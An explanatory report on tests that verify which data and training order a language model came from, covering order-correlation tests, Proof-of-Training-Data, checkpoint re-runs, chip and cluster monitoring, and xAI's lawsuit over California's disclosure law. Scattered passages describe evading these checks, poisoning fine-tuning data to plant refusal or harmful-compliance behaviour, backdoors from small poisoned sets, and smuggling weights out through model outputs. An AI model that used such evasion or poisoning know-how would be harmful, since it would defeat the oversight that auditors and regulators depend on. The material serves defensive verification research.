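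If the suspect model had nothing to do with this training run, its scores would have been the same under any shuffle, and all 120 orders of the five documents would have been equally likely. Eight of them give a correlation of at least 0.8, so the p-value is 8/120, or 6.7%. This calculation is exact and doesn't depend on what the documents contain or how anyone trained the suspect model. But even a perfect match among five documents would give a p-value of 1/120, or 0.8%, which is too weak to support an accusation.

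Real tests need far more examples because the correlations are typically only 0.001 to 0.1. For large samples, a standard formula replaces the counting. Reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, takes about 3,150 examples if the correlation is 0.1, 315,000 if it is 0.01, and 31.5 million if it is 0.001.

A single example is poor evidence even under ideal conditions. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining of Ai2's OLMo 2 1B with 7,814 documents inserted. They used Ai2's own run as the reference, which had the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. Their basic score, the difference from step 3, identified only 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents.

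The choice of reference model matters a great deal. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested Pythia's deduplicated 6.9-billion-parameter model against its own training order, using 20 million tokens:

| Reference model | p-value |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.008 |
| Pythia 160M, standard Pile | 0.001 |
| Pythia 6.9B, standard Pile | 8 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The best reference model is one of similar ability trained on similar data in a different order. Using a reference model reduced the number of queries needed about tenfold across the model families tested.

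The idea behind the test contradicts the original Pythia paper, which found that order had little effect on memorisation. Potts (2026), a co-author of the test, recalls in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* that this result discouraged at least one of the test's inventors. Potts also shows that, at a checkpoint from step 80,000, a model's loss was lowest on examples from step 75,000, followed by those from steps 50,000, 25,000 and 5,000. It was highest on examples from step 100,000, on which the model had not yet trained. A model trained on a different order showed no such ranking. Biderman, the first author of the Pythia paper, now accepts in *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) that models memorise later data more.

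### Results with access to the model

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all derived from Pythia or OLMo. Other developers had made many of them by supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, or averaging the weights of several models. The researchers used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for each Pythia model and at least a million for each OLMo model. They report p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or less in all but six cases, but their detailed results include seven higher values.

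Four of the seven were Pythia models with 1.4 billion parameters. In three of these, fine-tuning had raised the loss on pretraining text from about 3 to between 4.5 and 5.6, so the typical probability of the correct token fell from 5% to around 1% or less. The researchers conclude that these models escaped detection only by becoming much worse. That is probably true for a general chatbot, but one of the three was a finance model, and its owner may not care how well it predicts ordinary web pages.

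Two of the other exceptions came from an OLMo model that had begun a second pass over its data. The order of the second pass was unavailable, so the researchers used the order of the first, whose effect on the model had weakened. The p-values were still about 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵, but a complete log would probably have given stronger evidence.

The trace survives a lot of further training. The order of the data in Pythia's first 70,000 steps was still detectable in the 6.9-billion-parameter model 70,000 steps later, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶. Banaei and colleagues also put their model through Ai2's full post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and 89% of the average effect of the inserted documents remained.

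When a service returns only text, not probabilities, the developer can send the first 16 tokens of a training example and check whether the reply begins with the correct next token. One reply to each of three million training examples from OLMo-7B gave a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. For services that do return probabilities, Kuditipudi and colleagues estimate that a test with 64 million tokens would cost $179 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. They expect this to be enough for a p-value below 10⁻³ in most cases.

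### Why similar outputs are weaker evidence

A simpler approach is to check whether two models give similar answers, but this can confuse shared data with shared weights. The table compares Pythia 1.4B with a fine-tuned copy of itself and with the separately trained model of the same size from the deduplicated Pile:

| Model | Derived from Pythia 1.4B? | Similarity of outputs | p-value in the order test |
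|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on software documentation | Yes | 0.77 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Trained on the deduplicated Pile | No | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The separate model's outputs are more similar to the original's than the real copy's are, and a published similarity test would have wrongly classified the separate model as a derivative. The order test classifies both models correctly.

Newer similarity tests still have this problem. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compares the words that models' internal representations point to on 250 factual prompts. Models trained separately on identical data had an average similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.39 for fine-tuned models with a shared base.

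Two other methods from 2026 also work without an order log. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) handles models with several ancestors, which are common because developers merge models. It repeatedly searches for a candidate that is more similar to the suspect than expected, and stops when none remains. *Stemma* (2026) restricts a model's answers to a fixed set of choices, so that changes in wording matter less, and checks whether the suspect has inherited the source model's pattern of decisions. When an order log exists, the order test provides stronger evidence than these methods because its false positive rate doesn't depend on how similar unrelated models are.

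### The mislabelled Pythia model

The order test also exposed a mistake in one of the best-documented model families. According to EleutherAI's documentation, pythia-2.8b-deduped was trained on the deduplicated Pile. Kuditipudi and colleagues compared it with both training orders:

| Published name | p-value, standard order | p-value, deduplicated order |
|---|---|---|
| pythia-2.8b | 5 × 10⁻⁶² | 0.35 |
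| pythia-2.8b-deduped | 1 × 10⁻⁶⁰ | 0.91 |
| pythia-2.8b-deduped-v0 (earlier version) | 0.73 | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁹ |

The published model almost certainly trained on the standard Pile. The earlier version had the right data, so the error arose when EleutherAI retrained the suite or uploaded the new files. The error probably also explains the mismatch that led Lesci and colleagues to leave the 2.8-billion-parameter model out of their 2024 memorisation study.

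*Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an independent follow-up, checked the finding by training the model from its published initial weights on each version of the Pile, with help from EleutherAI staff. In every comparison, the weights from the standard Pile were closer to the published ones. In the closest reproduction, the distances were 2.36 for the standard Pile and 2.63 for the deduplicated one. A 70-million-parameter model with no suspected error showed the opposite result, as expected. The author calls the evidence "convincing but not conclusive" because the gaps are small and no run reproduced the published weights exactly, but together with the order test it leaves little doubt about the finding.

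The follow-up also found that the current files for the standard 2.8-billion-parameter model were copies or near-copies of the files labelled as deduplicated. The engineers may have loaded the wrong data, or someone may have uploaded one model under both names. The order test can't show which happened, because it shows only which data order the model was trained on.

The mislabelling of the smallest models, which affected the *PolyPythias* comparisons, went in the opposite direction. EleutherAI did not correct it for one of them until 27 February 2026, according to the model's download page, *Pythia-14M*.

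These errors affected research because, as Kuditipudi and colleagues note, researchers commonly use pythia-2.8b-deduped to study how training works. Anyone who looked up its batches in the deduplicated order log found the wrong examples at every step. Researchers who compared it with the standard model to measure the effect of removing duplicates were comparing two models trained on the same data, or possibly two copies of one model.

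File hashes would not have revealed the mistake, because they can't show which data a set of weights was trained on. The order test can, so developers could use it to check their own labels before a release. Scoring a million 64-token passages with a 6.9-billion-parameter model takes about 75 minutes on one graphics processor.

### When only text is available

Sometimes the developer can't query the suspect model and has only text, such as the posts of a social media account it believes is automated. Kuditipudi and colleagues tried two versions of the test for this case.

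The first searches the training data for phrases of up to eight tokens from the suspect text, counts the matches in each batch, and correlates the counts with the order of the batches. A model tends to repeat phrases it saw recently, so text from a copy should match late batches more often. The researchers indexed almost a fifth of the data from Pythia's first 100,000 steps, which took up 258 gigabytes. They then tested text from the 6.9-billion-parameter model at that point and after further training. The table gives median p-values:

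| Tokens of suspect text | At step 100,000 | After 10,000 more steps | After 43,000 more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million | 0.025 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| 6.4 million | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.42 |
| 19.2 million | 0.0003 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

The paper says this version needs several hundred thousand tokens, but that seems too low, because the median p-value with 640,000 tokens was 0.30 even without further training. At 30 tokens per post, 1.28 million tokens is about 43,000 posts. The researchers suggest using this version to estimate how much of the text on a whole platform comes from a model.

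The second version needs much less text but more computation. The developer repeats the end of the run several times from a late checkpoint, shuffling the remaining data differently each time. The developer then compares how well the original model and the retrained copies predict the suspect text. If the original does better by several times the normal variation among the copies, the text probably came from the original or a model derived from it.

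For models with 3 million parameters trained on children's stories, repeating the last 2% of training gave p-values below 0.001 from only 320 tokens of text. The test stopped working once the suspect model had been fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as the original run used.

To try a larger model without retraining it, the researchers used the three versions of OLMo 2 7B that Ai2 had trained on the same last 50 billion tokens in different orders. They generated 640 tokens with one version and used the other two for comparison. The median p-value was 0.0014, but this result is weaker than it looks. With three versions, an unrelated text would fit the original best one time in three, so the low p-value depends on assuming that the scores are normally distributed, with a spread estimated from two models. A convincing test would require many more retrained copies.

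### What can defeat the test

The p-values are valid only if the developer shuffled the data randomly. If easy texts came first and difficult ones last, many unrelated models would show a correlation with the order. Developers often train in stages with different data, but the test still works within any stage that has its own shuffle.

The order must also be unique to the developer. All the standard Pythia models share one order, so the test can show that a suspect model descends from one of them, but not which one. If someone trained a new model on EleutherAI's preshuffled files without copying any weights, that model would also test positive.

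Late examples don't always leave a stronger trace than early ones. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, documents from the first 4,000 updates initially raised the model's log-likelihood by 0.084 per token, and 21% of that gain remained at the end. Documents from after update 20,000 gained only 0.022, but 82% of it remained. Both groups therefore finished with a gain of about 0.018. The learning rate fell steadily to zero during this stage, which almost exactly offset the forgetting. A model trained this way could be a copy and still show little correlation with the data order of that stage. A negative result therefore can't clear a suspect, although this effect doesn't make false accusations more likely.

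A competitor might also distill the developer's model by training a new model on its answers. Potts reports that in pilot experiments the test detected this only with enormous sets of answers, possibly as large as the original training data. Potts considers it an open question whether someone could hide a copied model with little effort, for example by editing its weights.

### Disclosing the order of one source

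An outsider can't check a developer's result without the training examples and their order, which many developers keep secret for legal or commercial reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues propose that such developers disclose the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia documents. If the developer shuffled all its training data together, the Wikipedia documents are in random order too, so the p-values remain exact.

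The test may need documents from only one source. One passage from each of Olmo 3's Wikipedia and Wikibooks documents would give four times as many passages as most of the OLMo tests used. The developer can list the documents in order without giving their training steps, because Spearman's correlation uses only ranks. Leaving out the steps avoids revealing Wikipedia's share of the data mixture, which anyone could work out from the number of Wikipedia examples within a given number of steps.

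A dishonest developer could still invent the order by measuring the suspect model's likelihoods, sorting the Wikipedia documents to match, and presenting the result as its training log. It could also try several sources and disclose only the one with the lowest p-value. A developer that expects to need this evidence should therefore choose the source and publish a commitment to its document order when it releases the model, before there is a suspect model to match.

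## Proving to an outsider which data a model was trained on

A commitment stops a developer from changing its training log later, but the log may already have been false when the developer committed to it. To check, an outsider has to compare the log with the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to do this, called Proof-of-Training-Data.

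The Prover is the developer that trained the model and claims to have used certain data. The Verifier is the outsider that checks the claim, such as a regulator or another country's government. The Prover gives the Verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints ending with the finished model. The goal is a set of tests that an honest Prover will almost always pass and that a Prover that misreports the data will almost always fail.

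A Prover might hide banned data, such as examples of cyberattacks, or report less training than it did to stay below a legal threshold. It might also claim safety training it never carried out. Choi and colleagues assume that a Prover will lie only if it expects not to be caught, so a high chance of detection should deter it.

The Verifier could repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all the developers combined. Choi and colleagues also rule out cryptographic proofs of the entire computation as too slow. Their own tests need much less computation but give no mathematical guarantee, and a transcript that is wrong about only a few examples will almost certainly pass.

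### A seed computed from the data

Developers usually pick a seed arbitrarily, such as 42 for OPEN-1B and 1234 for Pythia. With a seed like this, a developer could train on one document and report another of the same length, and the order of all the other documents would stay the same. In Proof-of-Training-Data, the Prover computes the seed from the hash of every item in the dataset:

```
seed = H( H(d1) + H(d2) + ... + H(dn) + r )
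```

H is a public hash function, and + means writing the digests one after another. The Prover chooses r, a 32-bit number, which lets it train several models on the same data with different seeds. Public pseudorandom generators turn the seed into the model's starting weights and the order of the data. The last items in that order are kept out of training as a validation set.

Here is an invented example with four documents and two-digit digests:

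| | Original data | After changing one word in B |
|---|---|---|
| Digests of A, B, C and D | 41, 07, 93, 58 | 41, 64, 93, 58 |
| Joined together, with r = 12 | 4107935812 | 4164935812 |
| Seed (the hash of that string) | 6620 | 1385 |
| Order of the data | C, A, D, B | B, D, C, A |

Changing one word in B changed the position of all four documents. Four documents have only 24 possible orders, so a dishonest Prover could keep editing B until the original order came back, which would take about 24 attempts on average. For 100 documents, the number of possible orders has 158 digits, so this approach is hopeless.

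The Verifier can recompute the order from the digests and r alone, so the Prover can show which example numbers belong to which step without revealing any text. When the Verifier later needs a particular example for a test, it can check the text against that example's digest. Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the digests in a Merkle tree for this purpose.

Researchers have already forged training transcripts for small neural networks to support false claims about the training data. Fixing the data order before training guards against such forgeries because the Prover has to choose all its data before it knows what the weights will be at any step, so it can't tailor an example to them. If it changes the data afterwards, the order no longer fits the checkpoints.

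Deriving the starting weights from the seed also prevents the Prover from starting with a model it has already trained and presenting those weights as random. Choi and colleagues argue informally that a Prover could not find a seed whose starting weights lead to a chosen finished model. The units in a layer can swap places without changing what the network computes, so a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 equivalent arrangements. Training is equally likely to reach any of them, so a given seed is very unlikely to lead to the one the Prover needs. The argument fails for models with a single best set of weights, such as linear regression, and Choi and colleagues leave a proof for neural networks to later work.

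### Testing the log against the model's memory

The recomputed order shows what should have happened. To check whether it did, the Verifier uses the fact that a model remembers an example best just after training on it. Choi and colleagues call the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints a segment, and score each example as follows:

```
memorisation at a checkpoint = average loss on validation examples − loss on this example
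jump in a segment = memorisation at its end − memorisation at its start
```

The jump is essentially the difference-in-differences calculation that Lesci and colleagues later used to study how Pythia models forget.

One example is weak evidence, so the Verifier samples many of those the log lists for the segment and counts how many have a larger jump than the median across all the training data. If the log is false, each example has a 50% chance of exceeding the median. The probability that at least 60 out of 100 would do so is then 2.8%, and the probability that at least 600 out of 1,000 would is less than one in a billion.

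The test shows only that the model trained on the examples in the right segment, so in a Pythia run it would check the log to the nearest 1,000 steps. The Prover must save at least two checkpoints per pass over the data so that there is another segment to compare with. Kuditipudi and colleagues' order test looks for a similar trace in a finished model, after most of the model's memory of the examples has faded. The trace is much stronger here because the Verifier has the checkpoints from just before and just after each example.

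### How much could the Prover have left out?

The same scores also give an upper limit on how many of the claimed examples the Prover skipped. The Verifier finds the jump below which the lowest tenth of the validation examples fall. Few examples that the model trained on will have jumps that small. Skipped examples behave like validation examples, so about a tenth of them will. This gives:

```
share skipped ≤ (share of claimed examples below the cutoff)
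                ÷ (share of validation examples below the cutoff)
```

Suppose the Verifier samples 1,000 examples from a segment. If the Prover had skipped 300 of them, about 30 of those 300, or 10%, should fall below the cutoff. If the Verifier finds only 5 of the 1,000 below it, or 0.5%, the Prover skipped at most about 5% of the examples (0.5% ÷ 10%). The true figure could be zero, because a few examples the model did train on can also fall below the cutoff. A high result is therefore a reason to investigate the segment further, but does not prove that the Prover skipped anything.

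### Re-running a segment despite hardware noise

The most direct check is to load the checkpoint at the start of a segment, train on the reported examples in the reported order, and compare the result with the next checkpoint. This check comes from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method for showing who trained a model. The Verifier re-runs any segment where the omission limit is too high, the validation loss changes abruptly, or the weights move unusually far. It also re-runs some segments at random, because if the Prover added secret data to every segment, none would stand out.

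Even a faithful re-run of training rarely produces exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding 100 gives 101. Processors add many values in parallel, and *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the results can differ between types of hardware, and even on the same hardware if the processor schedules the work differently.

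Choi and colleagues therefore allow for a tolerance. They divide the distance between the re-run and reported weights by the distance the weights moved during the segment:

```
error = distance between the re-run and reported checkpoints
        ÷ average distance of these two from the starting checkpoint
```

If the weights moved 10 units during the segment and the re-run ends 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is about 2%. The Verifier can re-run the same segment several times to see how much honest results vary, then set the tolerance just above that. With a lower tolerance, the Verifier would sometimes reject honest Provers, while a higher one would leave more room for cheating.

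Another approach is to remove the noise. Donaghy and colleagues built OPEN-1B with arithmetic that gives identical results on ordinary processors, NVIDIA graphics processors and Apple chips. They published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and software that lets anyone re-run any step, so a Verifier could demand an exact match. However, the matrix multiplications that make up most of the computation ran several times slower than in standard software.

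Exact re-runs add less overhead if both sides use suitable hardware. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports fine-tuning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and exactly reproducing all 2,100 tested steps, 300 of them from the largest model. Making training reproducible slowed each step by about 9% to 11% in the main runs and barely changed accuracy.

Repeating a training run with some methods also requires a record of more than the data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes groups of processors that train separately and combine their updates as soon as enough groups are ready. Which groups contribute to an update depends on network delays and hardware failures, so the same seed and data can still produce a different model. The software records what happened on an "event tape", which a developer can use to repeat the run exactly.

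### Experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia

Choi and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design. The run took 18,000 steps on about 8.8 billion tokens of web text, slightly less than one pass over the data, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of the examples it saw between two checkpoints was highest at the second of the two. The pattern also appeared in a run with two passes over the data, and disappeared when the researchers compared the checkpoints with a different data order.

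They also tested Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using EleutherAI's published data order. Memorisation was easier to see in the larger models. It was weak near the end of the 70-million-parameter run, probably because the learning rate had fallen, but still clear in the last few checkpoints of the largest model. This trend is encouraging for audits of bigger models, though a billion parameters is small by current standards.

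The researchers then simulated four kinds of false transcript on GPT-2:

| What the Prover did | Simulation | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Joined two runs and reported them as one | Switched runs after the ninth checkpoint | The weights jumped, and the model had no memory of earlier segments |
| Made up checkpoints instead of training | Averaged real checkpoints in varying proportions | The model did not remember the claimed examples at the right checkpoints |
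| Trained on extra data | Added 50% more web text, or 5% computer code, to one segment | The weights moved too far, and a re-run gave a different result |
| Skipped data it claimed to have used | Left out 5%, 50% or 95% of the examples | The omission limit rose |

The Verifier can't rely on the loss curve, because the researchers could choose made-up checkpoints whose validation loss looked normal. A sample of just 1% of the data was enough to expose them. The omission limit, also calculated from 1% of the data, consistently distinguished honest segments from those with even 5% missing. It worked well on the two larger Pythia models but was too loose to be useful on the smallest. For the largest, it stayed at about 5% on honest data when the researchers used only one checkpoint every 5,000 steps, so a Prover may not need to save checkpoints often.

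These tests add about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training. For every segment, the Verifier computes the loss on 1% of the claimed examples at two checkpoints, plus the loss on equally large samples of validation data and of the training data in general. In total, it calculates 4% as many losses as there were training examples. Calculating a loss takes about a third as much computation as training on an example, which gives 1.33%. This excludes re-running segments, and re-running one of the 18 segments in the GPT-2 experiment would add another 5.6%.

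### What the protocol misses

The main gap is in detecting small additions of data. The memorisation tests can't find them because the Verifier doesn't know which text to test, and a few extra examples change the weights too little to stand out. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or backdoors for this reason. The smallest addition they tested, on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, was 1/32 of one segment's data, or about 0.02% of the whole run. The 250 poisoned documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' largest model made up 0.00016% of its training tokens, a share more than 100 times smaller.

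*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a different sampling method, meant to show either that a model trained on particular data or that it did not. The Verifier can reduce the chance of missing a lie by checking more samples. The method would help a Verifier check for banned texts, but the Verifier would first need to know which texts to look for.

Proof-of-Training-Data also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. The model learns from answers it generates during training, so the Prover can't include them in the seed. When data arrives in stages, the Prover can compute a new seed for each stage, but only if it has all of that stage's data before the stage begins. The lack of coverage for reinforcement learning matters because it has become a standard part of training, and because test puzzles leaked into Olmo 3's data during reinforcement learning.

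Another obstacle is confidentiality, because in the basic version the Verifier receives the data, code and weights and has to keep them secret. The Verifier also needs hardware that can repeat parts of the run, which may be unaffordable for the largest models. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Prover could instead re-run a segment itself and save more checkpoints within it. The Verifier would then repeat its tests on these shorter segments, and the process would continue until a segment was short enough for the Verifier to re-run.

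### How many segments to check

Berghoff's 2020 proposal came before these memorisation tests, so its Verifier can only re-run segments, and has to choose which. The Prover adds its checkpoints to the signed record of hashes and training order, and the Verifier picks segments at random. If the Prover falsified a of the m segments and the Verifier re-runs v of them, the chance that all the false ones go unnoticed is:

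```
chance of missing them ≈ (1 − a/m)^v
```

If 5 of 2,500 segments are false and the Verifier re-runs 50 at random, it misses all 5 false ones about 90% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, it would have to re-run about 45% of the training. Tests that take little compute are therefore useful, because the Verifier can run them on every segment and use the results to choose which ones to re-run.

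Berghoff ran no experiments but estimates that a network with about 134 million parameters would need up to 1 gigabyte of storage per checkpoint, or twice that with the optimiser state. The paper also assumes that a re-run gives exactly the same weights, so ordinary hardware noise would make an honest Prover fail verification.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines random checks with a measured tolerance, for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model. The company commits to its checkpoints using Merkle trees and puts the roots on a blockchain, a public ledger that it can't alter. A committee then re-runs randomly drawn intervals. The draw happens only after the roots are published, so the company can't prepare those intervals specially.

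The committee compares the gradients that the re-run and reported weights produce on the same batch, rather than the weights themselves. To find out how much honest results differ, Su and colleagues ran the same training on ten types of graphics processor, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. They recorded the whole distribution of differences, because an average could hide a large change to a few weights, and then set the limits at three times the differences they had seen. Even before tripling, these limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps in the main tests. With the tripled limits, the highest rejection rate was 1.1%, when they applied limits from one dataset to another.

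The method detected every instance of four common shortcuts, such as skipping part of a batch or using less precise arithmetic. Su and colleagues also tried to steer a model towards 100 chosen wrong answers while staying within the limits of different tests:

| Test on Qwen3-4B | Wrong answers produced |
|---|---|
| No test | 86% |
| Memorisation score only | 86% |
| Distance between weights, checked every step | 0% |
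| Distance between weights, checked every 400 steps | 31% |
| Distance between weights, checked every 2,000 steps | 100% |
| Gradient differences, at any interval tested | 0% |

The memorisation test unsurprisingly made no difference here, because the model still trained on the claimed examples. Su and colleagues tested a memorisation score on its own, over segments of ten steps, so the result doesn't show that Choi and colleagues' full protocol would fail. The distance results are more worrying. Choi and colleagues measure distance somewhat differently, but their segments were 1,000 steps long, which gives noise in an honest run time to build up.

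Having a committee of five check 5% of a million-step run, in intervals of 2,000 steps, added 14.3% to the computing cost. The long intervals also reduced the company's storage from 90.6 terabytes to about 46 gigabytes. But if the company cheats in only one of the 500 intervals, the committee has a 95% chance of missing it. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that the company loses if caught, and calculate that about $493 would be enough in their example. This could deter a contractor that wants to save money, but not one that stands to gain far more by planting a backdoor.

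The largest model in these tests had 4 billion parameters, and most runs changed only about 25 million of them. The method also gives the committee access to the training data, so it does not help a developer that wants to keep its data secret.

### Checking each step during training

A Verifier that waits until the end of a run may discover a problem only after the developer has paid for the rest of the training. *Pots* (short for Proof-of-Training-Steps; Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking each step as it happens, mainly to catch an employee who secretly trains on poisoned data. After each step, the trainer reports the batch and the new weights. An auditor starts from the same earlier checkpoint, trains only the last layers on the reported batch, and compares those layers with the trainer's.

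This shortcut works for a single step because the change to the last layers depends only on the batch and the weights before the step, so it is the same whether or not the earlier layers also change. After several steps, the auditor's frozen layers differ from the trainer's updated ones, and the comparison becomes less reliable. Tests over one to four steps confirmed this.

Seddik and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and poisoned the data with examples that taught the models to refuse ordinary requests or comply with harmful ones. For most models, checking only the final layer revealed a false report when about 10% of the batch was poisoned. For a Llama model, the share had to reach 50%, although checking a few more layers improved detection. If the trainer also took three hidden steps, the difference grew more than threefold.

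The check took as little as a third as long as a training step. Checking every step would take much more computation than Choi and colleagues' 1.3%, but the auditor could choose steps at random. Both sides need identical hardware, and Seddik and colleagues haven't tested the method on pretraining. Poisoned documents scattered through a pretraining run would probably be harder to detect, since one poisoned example makes up only 0.1% of a Pythia batch of 1,024. As in Berghoff's scheme, poisoned data passes the check if the trainer reports it.

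### Records outside the developer's control

All these methods can check only runs that the developer has disclosed. To detect secret runs, Shavit (2023) proposes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that the chips keep records. Software built into each chip would save a hash of the part of the model in the chip's memory at random moments. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips and ask the owner for a training transcript that explains each hash. Shavit left open how to check such a transcript, and Proof-of-Training-Data was a first attempt to do so.

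The chip could also save a hash of the training data and settings at the start of a run. This would prove that the developer chose them before the chip recorded any later weights. To protect trade secrets, Shavit suggests that the developer hand over only hashes at first, then later load the real data onto a disconnected computing cluster that both sides trust. The inspectors would learn only whether the tests passed.

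The number of inspections needed to catch a forbidden run depends on the run's size. Suppose a company owns 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year, enough for about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A random inspection has a 0.31% chance of selecting one of those chips. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of having saved at least one in the past 30 days, so the inspection succeeds about 0.3% of the time. With 771 inspections a year, the chance that all of them fail is about 10%.

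Larger runs are easier to find because they need more chips. For the same company, 60 inspections would be enough for a run about 13 times as large, while a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would require 24,300. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million future chips worldwide for runs of 10²⁵ operations. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021. The paper proposes a design but reports no experiments, and it doesn't cover small runs or the many chips already sold without the necessary security features.

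*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, April 2026) proposes recording data at a computing cluster's external connections instead of on its chips. A device on every data connection between the cluster and the outside world hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends only the hashes to the Verifier. The Prover stores the original data and must later produce whatever the Verifier asks about. Optical splitters copy the signals inside the device, so each side can check the other's equipment without having to trust it.

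Cankaya and colleagues estimate the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 graphics processors that answers users' requests at full speed. Under deliberately wasteful assumptions, a year of hashes would take up 200 petabytes and the original data 1,260 petabytes. Hard drives for the original data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cluster's cost. Hashing larger blocks of data and storing it more efficiently could reduce these amounts by several orders of magnitude.

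Nobody has built the device yet. The largest test was a software simulation that handled about 39 megabits per second. The cluster in the estimate would send out about 8,000 times as much, but existing network equipment can process data much faster than the simulation did. The harder problem is information hidden in a model's answers, which hardware noise makes difficult to rule out. In the worst case, someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a cluster of 200,000 processors in less than three days.

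The design mainly concerns traffic to and from users, but a record of incoming data could also help detect the small additions that Proof-of-Training-Data misses. If a developer brought undeclared documents into the cluster, the Verifier would have hashes that matched nothing in the declared dataset. These hashes would not show whether the model trained on the documents, or at which step, so the Verifier would still need an order log. The record would also omit any training text that another model generated inside the cluster.

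## xAI's lawsuit and data mixtures as trade secrets

An order log reveals a developer's data mixture, meaning which sources it trained on and in what proportions. Many developers regard their mixture as a trade secret. On 29 December 2025, xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish far less than an order log would reveal.

### What the law requires

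AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022 that Californians can use. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the law's list of twelve topics for the summary. These include the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, any cleaning of the data, and the dates when the developer first used each dataset. The law exempts some systems used for security, aircraft and national defence.

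The law doesn't specify how detailed a summary must be. According to *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026), the law also has no enforcement provision, so the state would probably have to rely on its unfair competition law. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted general summaries, and xAI has posted a limited one as a precaution.

The table compares the law's list with an order log whose manifest labels each document's source:

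| Information | Summary under AB 2013 | Order log with labelled manifest |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Names of sources or owners | The source of every document |
| Size | A number, which may be a range | The exact number |
| Proportions | Not on the list | Exact, for any part of the run |
| Repetition | Not on the list | How often the model trained on each document |
| Changes in the mixture | Date of each dataset's first use | The step at which each change happened |
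| Individual documents | Not on the list | A digest of each one |

Ranges reveal little about proportions. A developer that reports 1 to 10 billion web pages and 100 million to 1 billion code files could have used equal numbers of both, or 100 times as many web pages. An illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on a particular drawing would also learn little. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

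### The arguments in court

Information is a trade secret under California law if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that dataset sources, sizes and cleaning methods all qualify. According to the motion, a competitor that learned them could acquire the sources it lacked, use the sizes to help find gaps in its own data, and see from the cleaning methods which data xAI considers most useful. xAI says it restricts access to its datasets and makes all employees sign confidentiality terms.

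xAI concludes from this that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It also argues that the law compels speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and is too vague to follow. It contends that consumers care about how well a model works, and that only competitors could use technical details of the data.

California argued that xAI had no standing to sue and that the law regulates commercial speech, which has weaker constitutional protection (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal found that xAI had standing but refused to block the law while the case continues, because the company had not shown it was likely to win any of its claims.

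On the free speech claim, the judge accepted that the law probably regulates commercial speech. Before relying on a model's medical answers, for example, a customer might want to know whether the developer trained it on medical data. But the judge saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, since evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers.

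The judge also criticised xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). In the motion's main example, xAI suggested that some developers might train on legal texts from less obvious websites than their rivals use, but didn't say that it does so itself. xAI could hardly describe its secrets in a public filing, but it could have asked to show the judge specific evidence under seal.

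xAI appealed. In its May brief, it argued that California had defended the law only on the ground of "consumer curiosity", which is not a sufficient state interest, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). The state replied that transparency serves "an important governmental interest", as Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the appeals court to reverse the ruling, and by 28 November the court had not published a decision.

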